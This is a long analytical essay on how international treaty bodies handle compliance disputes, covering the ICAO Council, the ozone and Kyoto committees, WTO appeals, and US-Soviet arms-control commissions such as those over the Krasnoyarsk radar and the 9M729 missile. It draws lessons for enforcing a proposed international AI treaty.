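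A treaty could keep the political council but have independent lawyers, rather than delegates, handle the early stages of a case. The lawyers would hear the evidence and publish a draft decision with reasons. Delegates could still vote as their governments instructed, but the council could reject the draft only if it published its own reasons.

### A council that helps parties settle

Defenders of the system say its main purpose is to help governments reach an agreement. The seven disputes that states brought under Article 84 before 2022 ended without a ruling on the merits.

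| Dispute | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 1952 | A prohibited zone along the Afghan border | Negotiated settlement |
| Britain–Spain, 1967 | A prohibited area near Gibraltar | Postponed indefinitely in 1969 at the parties' request |
| Pakistan–India, 1971 | India's ban on Pakistani overflights | Withdrawn in 1976, after the ICJ upheld jurisdiction |
| Cuba–United States, 1996 | Cuban flights over American territory | Negotiated settlement |
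| United States–15 European states, 2000 | European limits on noisy aircraft | Settlement, with the Council's president as conciliator |
| Brazil–United States, 2016 | The American response to a mid-air collision over Brazil | Talks and a joint technical project |
| Qatar–four Arab states, 2017 | Airspace bans | Political agreement in 2021 |

Some of these results owed much to ICAO. ICAO's *Settlement of differences* describes how, in the Brazilian case, experts from the two countries worked on best practice for enforcing air rules abroad and took their proposals to the Assembly. The Council received regular reports on the talks. But the Gulf states settled for their own political reasons, and the Gibraltar dispute was only set aside.

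Alshamsi and Sipos, in *The Legal Concerns of the Settlement Disputes by the Council*, instead take the small number of cases as evidence that member states do not welcome the procedure. Both readings may be right, since governments that distrust the council as a judge have more reason to settle.

Settlement suits disputes in which each side wants something the other can give, such as a flight path. An AI treaty would produce some disputes of this kind, for instance over how inspectors should handle a company's secrets. Settlement is much less suited to a dispute over a hidden training run. Every month of talks would give the accused state more time to finish the run, and the treaty's other members, who would also be at risk, would have no say in the deal.

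### Does an appeal correct the errors?

The ICJ has decided three appeals from the Council's decisions, one in 1972 and two on the same day in 2020. All three concerned jurisdiction, and the judges upheld the Council each time. The MH17 case will be the first test of whether an appeal can correct a factual mistake.

How strict that test will be depends on how much the judges defer to the Council. Foysal expects them to re-examine both the law and the facts. He thinks they should still defer somewhat to the Council's assessment of the evidence, because otherwise the first hearing would become a "warm-up exercise", and he points out that courts often defer to administrative bodies.

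Courts usually defer to a specialist body's findings of fact because the body has expertise that they lack. The ICAO Council has expertise in air routes and safety standards, but it has no special skill in tracing a missile to a brigade, and it did not conduct the investigation. Full judicial review of the facts would be slower, but it would be the best answer to the charge that delegates voted on their governments' instructions. Under an AI treaty, judges could reasonably defer to inspectors on how much computing a cluster performed, and still decide for themselves whether the council drew a fair conclusion from that finding.

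The right to appeal also gives an accused state a way to delay. Since 1972 the ICJ has accepted appeals against decisions on jurisdiction alone, so a state can appeal once before the council considers the merits and again after it rules on them. Iran has made the first kind of appeal in a case about a Ukrainian airliner that its armed forces shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain took the case to the ICAO Council, which rejected Iran's objections to its jurisdiction on 17 March 2025. A month later Iran's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2025) brought that decision to the ICJ. The Court has since extended the deadlines for the second round of written arguments, according to the ICJ's *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council*. A treaty for a faster-moving field could allow a single appeal, after the council has ruled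 on the whole case.

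## Expert panels in the ozone, climate and trade treaties

Delegates on the ICAO Council vote as their governments instruct. Three other treaty systems leave some or all of the decision on a breach to a small committee or to independent experts. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. The agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO) restrict tariffs, subsidies and other barriers to trade.

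| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | WTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears the case | Ten states | Ten individuals | Usually three individuals, chosen for each case |
| Who can start one | Another party, the secretariat or the state itself | Expert reviewers, another party or the state itself | Another member |
| Who decides | The meeting of all parties | The ten individuals | All members, who can reject a ruling only unanimously |
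| Can the accused block it? | No, as Russia found in 1995 | No, but it can leave | Since 2019, yes, by appealing |
| Hardest consequence | Loss of trading rights | A smaller emissions allowance and a ban on selling permits | Trade retaliation by the winner |

### The ozone committee

Most environmental treaties have a clause on settling disputes. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that no government had ever used one, despite many breaches. The Montreal parties created an Implementation Committee that governments would find less confrontational. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* contains the procedure that they adopted in 1992:

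1. A case starts with a complaint from another party, a query from the secretariat, or a state's own admission that it cannot comply despite its best efforts.
2. A state that faces a complaint or a query has three months to reply, or longer if the circumstances require it.
3. The Committee looks for an "amicable solution". It can ask for more information, but it can visit a country only at that country's invitation.
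4. It sends recommendations to the yearly meeting of all the parties. A state involved in the case may not help to write or adopt them, even if it sits on the Committee.
5. The meeting decides. It can offer help, issue a caution or suspend specific rights, such as the right to trade in a controlled chemical.

In its early years the Committee mostly pursued missing data. It summoned 16 governments that had persistently failed to report, and four did not cooperate. Half of those it questioned brought some figures to the meeting or sent them shortly before. Threatening to cut off aid worked faster. Developing countries receive aid from the protocol's Multilateral Fund, and Victor reports that a threat to end Mauritania's produced almost immediate results.

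Many suspected breaches still turn out to be reporting mistakes. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non‑Compliance Procedure* (2026) describes how Zambia appeared to exceed its limit on refrigerant gases because officials had counted some mixtures and their ingredients separately. Israel did exceed a limit in 2024, when it used 4.33 tonnes of one group of chemicals, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, against a limit of 1.60. It reported the breach itself, blamed wartime needs, and was back under the limit in 2025.

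### Russia in 1995

Russia was the Committee's first hard case. Russia had to stop producing and consuming the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 1 January 1996. According to *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman 1996), it had met earlier limits only because its economy had collapsed. In May 1995 Russia and four other formerly communist countries warned a working group that they would have difficulty complying. None had formally opened a case, but the Committee treated the warning as an admission and opened one.

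Russia asked for up to five more years, financial help and no new limits on its exports. It argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the protocol, although Russia had ratified the stricter amendments of 1990. It also argued that the Soviet collapse was an event beyond its control and a fundamental change of circumstances. Iran made the same two arguments in 2026. Werksman concludes that Russia raised these points to win sympathy, since it never tried to leave the protocol.

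The Committee and Russia could not agree on monitoring and trade, so the Committee sent its proposals to the parties without Russia's full consent. The parties adopted them largely intact in December 1995. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* allowed Russia to export the chemicals to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, if it prevented their resale elsewhere. The parties also recommended foreign aid, on the condition that Russia settle with the Committee any questions about its reports.

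The decision permitted some exports and did not mention the rest, so it only implied a ban on them. Russia nevertheless moved to restrict its sales to developing countries. It had objected to the decision and demanded a vote, but the secretariat replied that under the parties' usual practice a single objection did not prevent consensus. Werksman calls this "consensus minus one" and thinks it may matter more than anything in the decision, because the parties had used it only once before, on a technical matter.

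The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, then paid Russia in stages, starting with a grant of $8.6 million. It made the second round depend on satisfactory answers to the Committee's questions. Russia's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, fell from 20,990 weighted tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That was a drop of 41 per cent, but Russia still expected to be in breach until at least 2000. It ended CFC production at the end of 2000, after foreign donors had agreed to pay for the closures. Russia therefore got roughly the five years it had wanted, but had to report on its progress and answer questions to continue receiving funds.

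### A first penalty, and empty seats

The parties first expressly used their power to suspend rights in November 2025, against North Korea. In 2023 the country had produced 24.77 weighted tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, after promising to produce none. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* bans all trade in these chemicals between North Korea and other parties until North Korea complies. The parties had cautioned it at three earlier meetings. It did not attend the November 2025 meeting, where they adopted the penalty without substantial discussion, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

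The penalty will probably achieve little, because no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021. North Korea says it cannot comply without the equipment and technology it was promised. The Multilateral Fund had approved about $23.6 million for it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*, but Security Council sanctions over its nuclear weapons stopped the projects. A system that relies on aid can do little for a government that other governments are trying to isolate. In July 2026 the Committee was still looking for a reliable way to contact North Korean officials.

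Russia could not block a decision against it in 1995, but it later kept the Committee from meeting for months by disputing one appointment. At the November 2025 meeting it opposed Czechia's candidacy for a seat, and the parties could not agree on the membership. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026), they filled the empty seats only on that day, after Czechia's region had settled on Azerbaijan. The Ozone Secretariat said a vote would have been the first in the protocol's 40 years.

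### How well the ozone rules worked

The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). By July 2026, 197 of the 198 parties had reported their data for 2024. The Committee deserves only part of the credit, because chemical companies developed substitutes, rich countries paid for much of the change in poorer ones, and the protocol bans trade in controlled chemicals with states that have not joined it.

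The figures also depend on what governments report. Scientists who measure the air have found that emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the protocol now covers, are 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year higher than reported and estimated emissions can explain. They trace 30 to 50 per cent of the excess to eastern China. China says it is working with scientists to find the sources and asks why other countries are not investigating their own emissions. Without the air measurements, nobody would know the reports were incomplete. A secret AI training run can't be detected by measuring the air in this way, so an AI treaty that relied on government reports would need some other independent check.

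The aid is shrinking too. The parties provided a record $965 million for 2024–2026, but in November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million left over from earlier, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports.

### Kyoto's Enforcement Branch

The Kyoto parties wanted a body closer to a court. Their procedures, published by the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC 2005), set up a compliance committee with two branches. The Facilitative Branch gave advice, and the Enforcement Branch ruled on whether industrialised countries had met their targets, reported their emissions properly and qualified to trade emission permits.

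The ten members of the Kyoto Protocol's Enforcement Branch served as individuals and had to have legal experience. If they couldn't agree, a ruling needed three quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of the others. Teams of experts reviewed each country's reports and could send a problem straight to the protocol's compliance committee, so no government had to accuse another. Reluctance to make such accusations has kept states from ever using challenge inspections for chemical weapons.

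Greece was the first country that the branch ruled against. The reviewers found that it had not properly maintained its national system for calculating emissions. The unresolved problems included staff competence and the ability to deliver figures on time, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol*. The branch used its fast procedure, which lets the state answer in writing and request a hearing before a preliminary finding, then answer again before the final decision. It made its preliminary finding on 6 March 2008, received Greece's further answer on 8 April and confirmed the finding on 17 April, according to UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2008).

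The ruling suspended Greece from emissions trading, a punishment that Reuters' *Greece suspended from UN Kyoto carbon trading* called unprecedented. Greece also had three months to submit a plan to repair its system. Reviewers visited, and on 13 November 2008 the branch restored Greece's trading rights. The case took less than a year. Greece had a clear way to regain its rights, which Syria lacked under the chemical weapons organisation's original suspension.

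The penalty for a country that exceeded its emissions target was fixed in advance. The branch would deduct 1.3 tonnes from the country's next allowance for every tonne of excess, so a country 10 million tonnes over would lose 13 million. The country would also have to submit a plan and stop selling permits. States could appeal only this kind of ruling, and only on the ground that they had not had a fair procedure. Appeals went to the meeting of all the parties, according to Climate Action Network (2021), a coalition of campaign groups.

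The deduction was weak because it came out of an allowance for a later period, and no country had to accept a target for that period.

### Canada leaves

Canada had promised to keep its average emissions in 2008–2012 at 6 per cent below their 1990 level. In 2008 the branch opened a case over Canada's register of emission permits, and Canada fixed the register within weeks. A much bigger problem was its emissions, which in 2010 were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level. The government estimated that buying enough permits to cover the gap would cost around 14 billion Canadian dollars.

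In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, as any party was allowed to do. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the target period ended, so the Enforcement Branch could not rule on whether Canada had met its emissions target. The MIRI drafts handle withdrawal better because they require a state to give up its large chip clusters before it leaves.

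Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol and took part fully in its first period formally met their targets. Nine of them had emitted more than their allowance and bought permits to cover the difference. But the formerly communist countries had far more permits than they needed because their industries had collapsed in the 1990s, the 2008 financial crisis cut emissions elsewhere, and the United States never joined.

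The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped Kyoto's Enforcement Branch. Its compliance committee has 12 experts, who must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. They can open a case when a government fails to submit a climate plan or a required report, but they cannot penalise it or rule that its plan is too weak. Negotiators wanted the United States, China and India in the treaty, and none of them would have accepted Kyoto-style penalties for missing a target. Each country therefore sets its own target and is not legally bound to meet it, so an enforcement body would have had little to enforce. *The New Generation of Environmental Noncompliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* finds that the procedures in other recent treaties also favour helping countries comply and exclude far-reaching suspensions of rights.

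Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, with its softer design, but the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Governments also leave treaties for reasons other than fear of penalties.

### The WTO and reverse consensus

Before the WTO opened in 1995, expert panels ruled on trade disputes, but a ruling took effect only if every government agreed to adopt it, so the loser could block it. Werksman notes that negotiators took decades to remove this veto. They did so by adopting reverse consensus, under which a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Members have never rejected a ruling this way. Snapback under the Iran deal works on a similar principle, since the consequence takes effect unless a vote stops it.

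A case goes through these stages:

1. A member asks another for talks. If they haven't settled after 60 days, it can ask for a panel. The accused can block the first request but not the second.
2. The two sides choose three panellists, who take no instructions from governments. If they cannot agree within 20 days, either side can ask the WTO's director-general to choose.
3. The panel hears both sides and publishes a reasoned report. It usually takes more than a year.
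4. Members adopt the report by reverse consensus, unless one side appeals to the Appellate Body. This was designed as a standing group of seven people, three of whom would hear each appeal on points of law.
5. The loser gets a reasonable period to comply, normally no more than 15 months. A further panel can check whether it has done so.
6. If it has not, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. Members grant this by reverse consensus too, and arbitrators can set the amount, which must match the continuing harm. There is normally no compensation for the past.

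Retaliation works best for countries with large markets. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate against the United States by up to $21 million a year over a ban on online gambling. Antigua was too small to put much pressure on the United States, which has never complied. Brazil did better in a case over American cotton subsidies. It won the right to retaliate by hundreds of millions of dollars a year, including by suspending American patents and copyrights. The United States then agreed in 2010 to pay Brazilian cotton growers $147 million a year, though most of the subsidies continued.

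That result was tolerable for cotton because money could make up for much of the harm to Brazil. It would be a bad result for a limit on AI training, because a rich government could pay the penalty and keep breaking the limit, and arbitrators would have no sensible way to estimate the danger to everyone else in money.

Compliance was high even when the losing government could veto a ruling. Robert Hudec, in *Enforcing International Trade Law* (1993), found that governments with valid complaints got full or partial satisfaction in nearly nine out of ten cases between 1948 and 1989, though the rate fell in the 1980s. William Davey put the rate of successful implementation in the WTO's first decade at about four in five. These figures don't show that the veto was harmless, because governments may have brought harder cases once the accused could no longer block them, and the WTO's rules covered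 more domestic policy.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

The negotiators removed the veto over rulings but kept it over the appointment of appeal judges, which still needs ordinary consensus. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment. It complained that the Appellate Body had invented obligations that members never accepted, treated its own past decisions as binding, missed its 90-day deadline and let judges finish cases after their terms had ended. Some other members shared parts of this criticism, but most wanted to fill the seats while negotiating reform. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear an appeal. The last judge left in November 2020.

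The right to appeal survived, however, and members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore appeal to an empty body and stop the case indefinitely, which restores the old veto. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". Indonesia did it in December 2022 after losing to the European Union over its ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States did it a month later over its steel and aluminium tariffs. In 2021 the EU gave itself the power to retaliate against countries that use this tactic, so it now decides for itself when to act, as states did before there were panels.

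In 2020, some WTO members began the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) as a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals. The MPIA relies on a WTO rule that lets two governments send a dispute to arbitration. Its participants promise in advance not to appeal to the Appellate Body in disputes with each other. Instead, three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear the appeal, normally within 90 days, and their award is binding.

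After Britain joined in June 2025, the arrangement covered 57 of the WTO's 166 members, including the EU, China and Japan. The United States and India have stayed out. Arbitrators gave their first award under it in December 2022, in a dispute between Colombia and the EU over frozen chips. In July 2025 they ruled largely for the EU against China over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. Two awards in five years are not many, but participants have less reason to appeal when they can't use an appeal to block a ruling.

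The arrangement shows that willing states can rebuild a court without the country that disabled it, but it doesn't help them in disputes with that country. To keep one country from disabling its court, an AI treaty could let judges stay until their successors arrive, or have an outsider fill any seat that has been empty for three months. The IAEA's arbitration clause already lets the president of the ICJ appoint an arbitrator when one side refuses to.

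### Does helping work better than punishing?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that governments usually mean to keep the treaties they sign. In their view, most breaches happen because the text is unclear, because a state lacks the money or officials to carry it out, or because change takes time. Punishment doesn't fix these problems, and it is expensive for the countries that impose it, so they use it rarely and unevenly. A treaty body should instead collect reports, ask for explanations, clarify the rules and provide help, which is often called the managerial approach.

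George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only mean that a treaty asks for little. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. The deeper the treaty, the more a state usually gains by cheating while the others comply. In simplified form, a state that cares only about its own gains will comply if

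*p* × *L* > *G*

where *G* is the gain from cheating, *p* the chance of punishment and *L* the loss it would cause. Suppose a breach is worth 10 to a government and the chance of punishment is one in two. The punishment must then cost more than 20. If a stricter limit makes the same breach worth 50, it must cost more than 100.

Kyoto's first period fits well with the argument that compliance is high mainly when treaties require little, and that demanding treaties need penalties. All 36 remaining countries complied, but many had to change little, and Canada withdrew when it faced a large bill. The ozone treaty is harder to reconcile with this argument, because it ended whole industries with almost no formal punishment. But it does not clearly support the managerial approach, which relies on help and persuasion, either. Good substitutes reduced the gain from cheating, and the ban on trade with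 non-members penalised countries that stayed out.

The cases suggest that the two approaches work best together. Zambia needed time to correct its figures, and a penalty would have been pointless. Greece lacked capacity, which Chayes and Chayes would have treated with advice, yet it repaired its system within seven months of losing its trading rights. Russia and Mauritania needed money, and the threat of losing it gave them a reason to answer questions. A treaty body can withhold such aid as a penalty without a vote on sanctions, but this works only against governments that need the aid.

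Under an AI treaty, a small country that had failed to register its data centres might well comply if it were given training and equipment. The United States and China would not need such help. A great power that hid a training run would know the rule and have the means to keep it. The argument of Downs and his colleagues is strongest in that case, because the gain from being the only one to cheat could be enormous.

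Governments would also be least willing to accept penalties in such a treaty. Victor found that the ozone treaty's strict limits helped keep its compliance procedure weak, because governments that were unsure they could meet the limits did not want a tougher body judging them. He thought other treaties could avoid this, and advised negotiators to negotiate the compliance system together with the limits, whereas the Montreal parties had left it until after they signed.

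## Two-party commissions between Washington and Moscow

Washington and Moscow set up joint commissions of their own officials for their nuclear arms treaties with each other. Neither side could outvote the other in these commissions, and the two governments never let an outside body rule on the treaties. The US–China council in MIRI's newer draft would work in much the same way.

### Three commissions

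In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, and an Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for such missiles. That December they created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) to deal with questions about both. The Federation of American Scientists' *STANDING CONSULTATIVE COMMISSION REGULATIONS* lists its nine short rules. Each government sent a commissioner and whatever advisers it wanted. The commissioners took turns in the chair and could publish their proceedings only if both agreed. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either could call an extra session.

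The SCC's rules did not mention voting, since a vote between two delegations could only be unanimous or tied. The American side worked from instructions that the president had approved, according to the CIA's *STANDING CONSULTATIVE COMMISSION (SCC)* (1976). The treaty provided no next step if the two sides disagreed, and the SCC could not impose sanctions, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) points out.

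The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Washington and Moscow had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by June 1991, and their inspectors visited each other's sites until 2001. The treaty created a Special Verification Commission to "resolve questions relating to compliance" (quoted in Reif, 2016, *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute*). The earlier Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) had only been asked to "consider" such questions. But the new commission could still resolve a question only if both sides agreed, so the stronger verb made little difference.

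New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission could adjust technical procedures without a formal amendment, but it could do nothing if one side stayed away. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in November 2022 Russia postponed a commission session in Cairo that was due to discuss resuming them. Three months later Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, and the commission did not meet again. The United States called the suspension invalid and withheld some of its own data as a countermeasure.

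### Satellites as evidence

The 1972 agreements allowed no inspections. Each side relied on "national technical means", the treaties' term for a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors. The parties promised in Article XII of the ABM Treaty (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, 1972) not to interfere with each other's technical means or defeat them by deliberate concealment. The MIRI drafts contain similar promises.

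Satellites can observe a state without its permission, so neither government could shut the other out as North Korea and Iran have shut out the IAEA's inspectors. But the accuser owns the evidence and decides how much to show. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, defended this arrangement at a secret Senate hearing, since declassified and recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He said he knew of no case where protecting intelligence sources had stopped the United States from raising and defending a complaint. He also wanted to keep Moscow unsure of what the Americans could detect, because he thought the uncertainty deterred cheating. That is sensible for a government watching a rival, but a judge could hardly accept evidence when the accuser decides how much to show.

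### What the SCC settled

A State Department report printed with the hearing lists the questions that each side had raised by 1979. These are some of them:

| Raised by | Suspicion | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New Soviet silos might hold extra missiles | Moscow said they were launch-control centres. American intelligence came to agree, and Washington closed the matter in 1977 |
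| United States | The Soviets were testing an air defense radar against long-range missiles | Moscow denied it, and the activity stopped a short time later |
| United States | The Soviets were late in dismantling old launchers | Moscow admitted that 41 were late and finished the work by an agreed date |
| Soviet Union | Large shelters hid work on American missile silos | Washington cut their size by almost half, then stopped using them in 1979 |
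| Soviet Union | The United States had not fully dismantled a missile defence site in Montana | Washington showed before-and-after photographs |

In the case of the late launchers, the SCC went beyond clarification and obtained a Soviet commitment that no more submarines carrying the replacement missiles would begin sea trials until the old launchers had been dismantled. This gave the Americans a deadline and a temporary restriction, much as a court might have ordered.

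Secrecy helped the two sides deal with disputes. The Soviets could switch off a radar without admitting they had misused it, and Graybeal argued that privacy let the two sides discuss an ambiguity before outsiders declared the treaty broken. Moscow valued this secrecy enough to complain in the SCC about American press leaks. But other countries, which would also have suffered in a nuclear war, had to trust the two governments' assurances that both were complying. Negotiators of an AI treaty with many parties could not easily ask other countries to accept the same arrangement.

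The SCC also wrote rules, including detailed procedures for dismantling launchers and a definition of when a radar had been "tested in an ABM mode". It had less success with the Soviet SS-19, a missile much larger than the one it replaced. The Interim Agreement barred the parties from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but it did not define "heavy". The United States had announced its own definition on the last day of the negotiations, but the Soviets had not accepted it. The SCC discussed the problem, then left it to the negotiators of the next treaty, who agreed on a definition. A neutral arbitrator might have decided sooner, but would probably have had to find that the Soviets had broken no rule.

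### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could also help direct a nationwide missile defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported that the Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory.

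Moscow said the station was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The two sides had never agreed on how to tell a space-tracking radar from other kinds. Edward Ifft, an American negotiator, thought this omission gave the Soviets their cover story (Ifft, 1988, in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*).

The United States based its case on the radar's position, direction and design. In January 1984 the government told Congress that the Soviet Union had "almost certainly" violated the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). By the end of 1987 it called the radar a clear violation. Reagan (1987), in *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives and the President*, argued that the radar closed a major gap in the Soviet warning network, and reported that the SCC discussed American concerns at its two sessions each year. The talks produced no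 correction. According to Everard, in *ARMS CONTROL DISCOURSE*, the Reagan administration had also played down the SCC in its first term, while accusations of Soviet cheating filled the press.

Officials on both sides privately knew more than their governments said. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) published an internal Soviet note of December 1986 that acknowledged the violation. A CIA report from June 1986 had correctly explained that the Soviets built the radar to fill a gap in their warning network, and put it inland to save money and be near transport. The report supported the charge of a breach but undercut the more alarming theory that the radar was meant to direct a nationwide defence.

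In September 1987 the Soviets let members of Congress visit the radar. The delegation took over 1,000 photographs and concluded that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say*). Reagan replied that the visit changed nothing. The treaty left some room for both readings. It expressly covered missile defence components "under construction", but its rule on early-warning radars only said that a party must not "deploy" them in the wrong place. The treaty did not provide for an arbitrator, though arbitrators routinely settle questions like this.

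The dispute turned into a negotiation. Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to construction in October 1987, but the American secretary of state, George Shultz, insisted on dismantling. At a review of the treaty in August 1988, the chief Soviet negotiator suggested that the two countries run the station together, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Americans refused and said new nuclear arms agreements were "impossible" while the radar stood (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). That same day a Soviet negotiator, Yuri Roslyakov, told Ifft privately that the radar was a "stupid mistake". He later added that those responsible were dead and that any solution must not humiliate Gorbachev. Ifft answered that the United States could not appear to pay for correcting a violation.

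In September 1989 Gorbachev promised President George H. W. Bush that he would take the radar station down without conditions. On 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, because two years earlier Shevardnadze had signed a memo that advised holding out for American concessions. Dismantling began in May 1990, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported.

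### The 9M729 missile

The United States began raising concerns about a new Russian cruise missile in 2013, and in July 2014 it publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty. It did not publish the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017. Russia first denied that the missile existed, according to American officials cited by The Moscow Times (2018), and then said the missile complied with the treaty because it could not fly more than 500 kilometres.

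Washington had given Moscow details such as the names of companies involved and the coordinates of tests. In November 2018 the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, publicly described how Russia had allegedly disguised the violation. He said Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. He said the tests together produced a banned weapon, though each could look lawful alone. Coats released no flight data that outsiders could check.

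Russia presented its main evidence in January 2019, when it showed journalists and foreign officers a launcher and a missile container near Moscow and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away. Observers could learn little about the range from a container, because range depends heavily on how much fuel a missile carries. A year earlier, an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) had suggested a better test, in which the Special Verification Commission would arrange for American experts to examine the missile, including the size of its fuel tanks, while Russia covered the parts that had no bearing on range. This resembles managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but nobody could order Russia to agree to it.

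Russia had its own complaints, about American drones, target missiles and a missile defence base in Romania. It said the launchers at the base could also fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied. The complaint had some basis, because in August 2019, about two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family.

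The commission met on 15 and 16 November 2016, for the first time in 13 years (Reif, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*, 2016). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, both sides presented their concerns but made no progress. A second session in December 2017 and three other meetings of technical experts brought no progress either. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply, and NATO foreign ministers agreed to declare Russia in "material breach" (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty*, 2018). The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and withdrew from the treaty on 2 August.

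Evidence from the war in Ukraine later strengthened the American case. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

### Why only one dispute ended in an admission

The radar's location and direction broke the treaty, and anyone could see both in a satellite picture. A missile's range cannot be photographed, so the United States had to rely on tracking data that it did not want to publish. Breaches of an AI treaty would more often resemble the missile case, because a satellite can find a large data centre but cannot measure the training run inside it.

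Better evidence only partly explains why the Soviets gave in. They denied the radar violation for six years while the pictures were available, and for almost three years after one of their officials had acknowledged it in writing. They gave in when the radar was holding up a treaty Gorbachev wanted to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The station was also unfinished, and he could blame his predecessors for it.

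Russia had much less to gain by confessing in 2018. Several of its battalions already had the missile, relations with Washington had been poor since the annexation of Crimea, and no new treaty was ready to sign. Arms Control Wonk (2019) suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that the Soviet General Staff's old resentment of the INF Treaty played a part. The American government was not eager to save the treaty either, since China was free to build the missiles that the treaty banned. Some Americans had felt the same about the ABM Treaty in 1988, when Ifft noticed "undisguised glee" in his own delegation that the radar dispute remained unresolved.

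### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and by early December nothing had replaced it. For the first time in over half a century, no treaty caps the two largest nuclear arsenals. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026)). The week the treaty expired, the two governments agreed to restore high-level contact between their armed forces, which may prevent an accident but gives neither side a right to inspect.

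In October the Kremlin was still calling for urgent negotiations, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026). They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war but announced no limits or commission.

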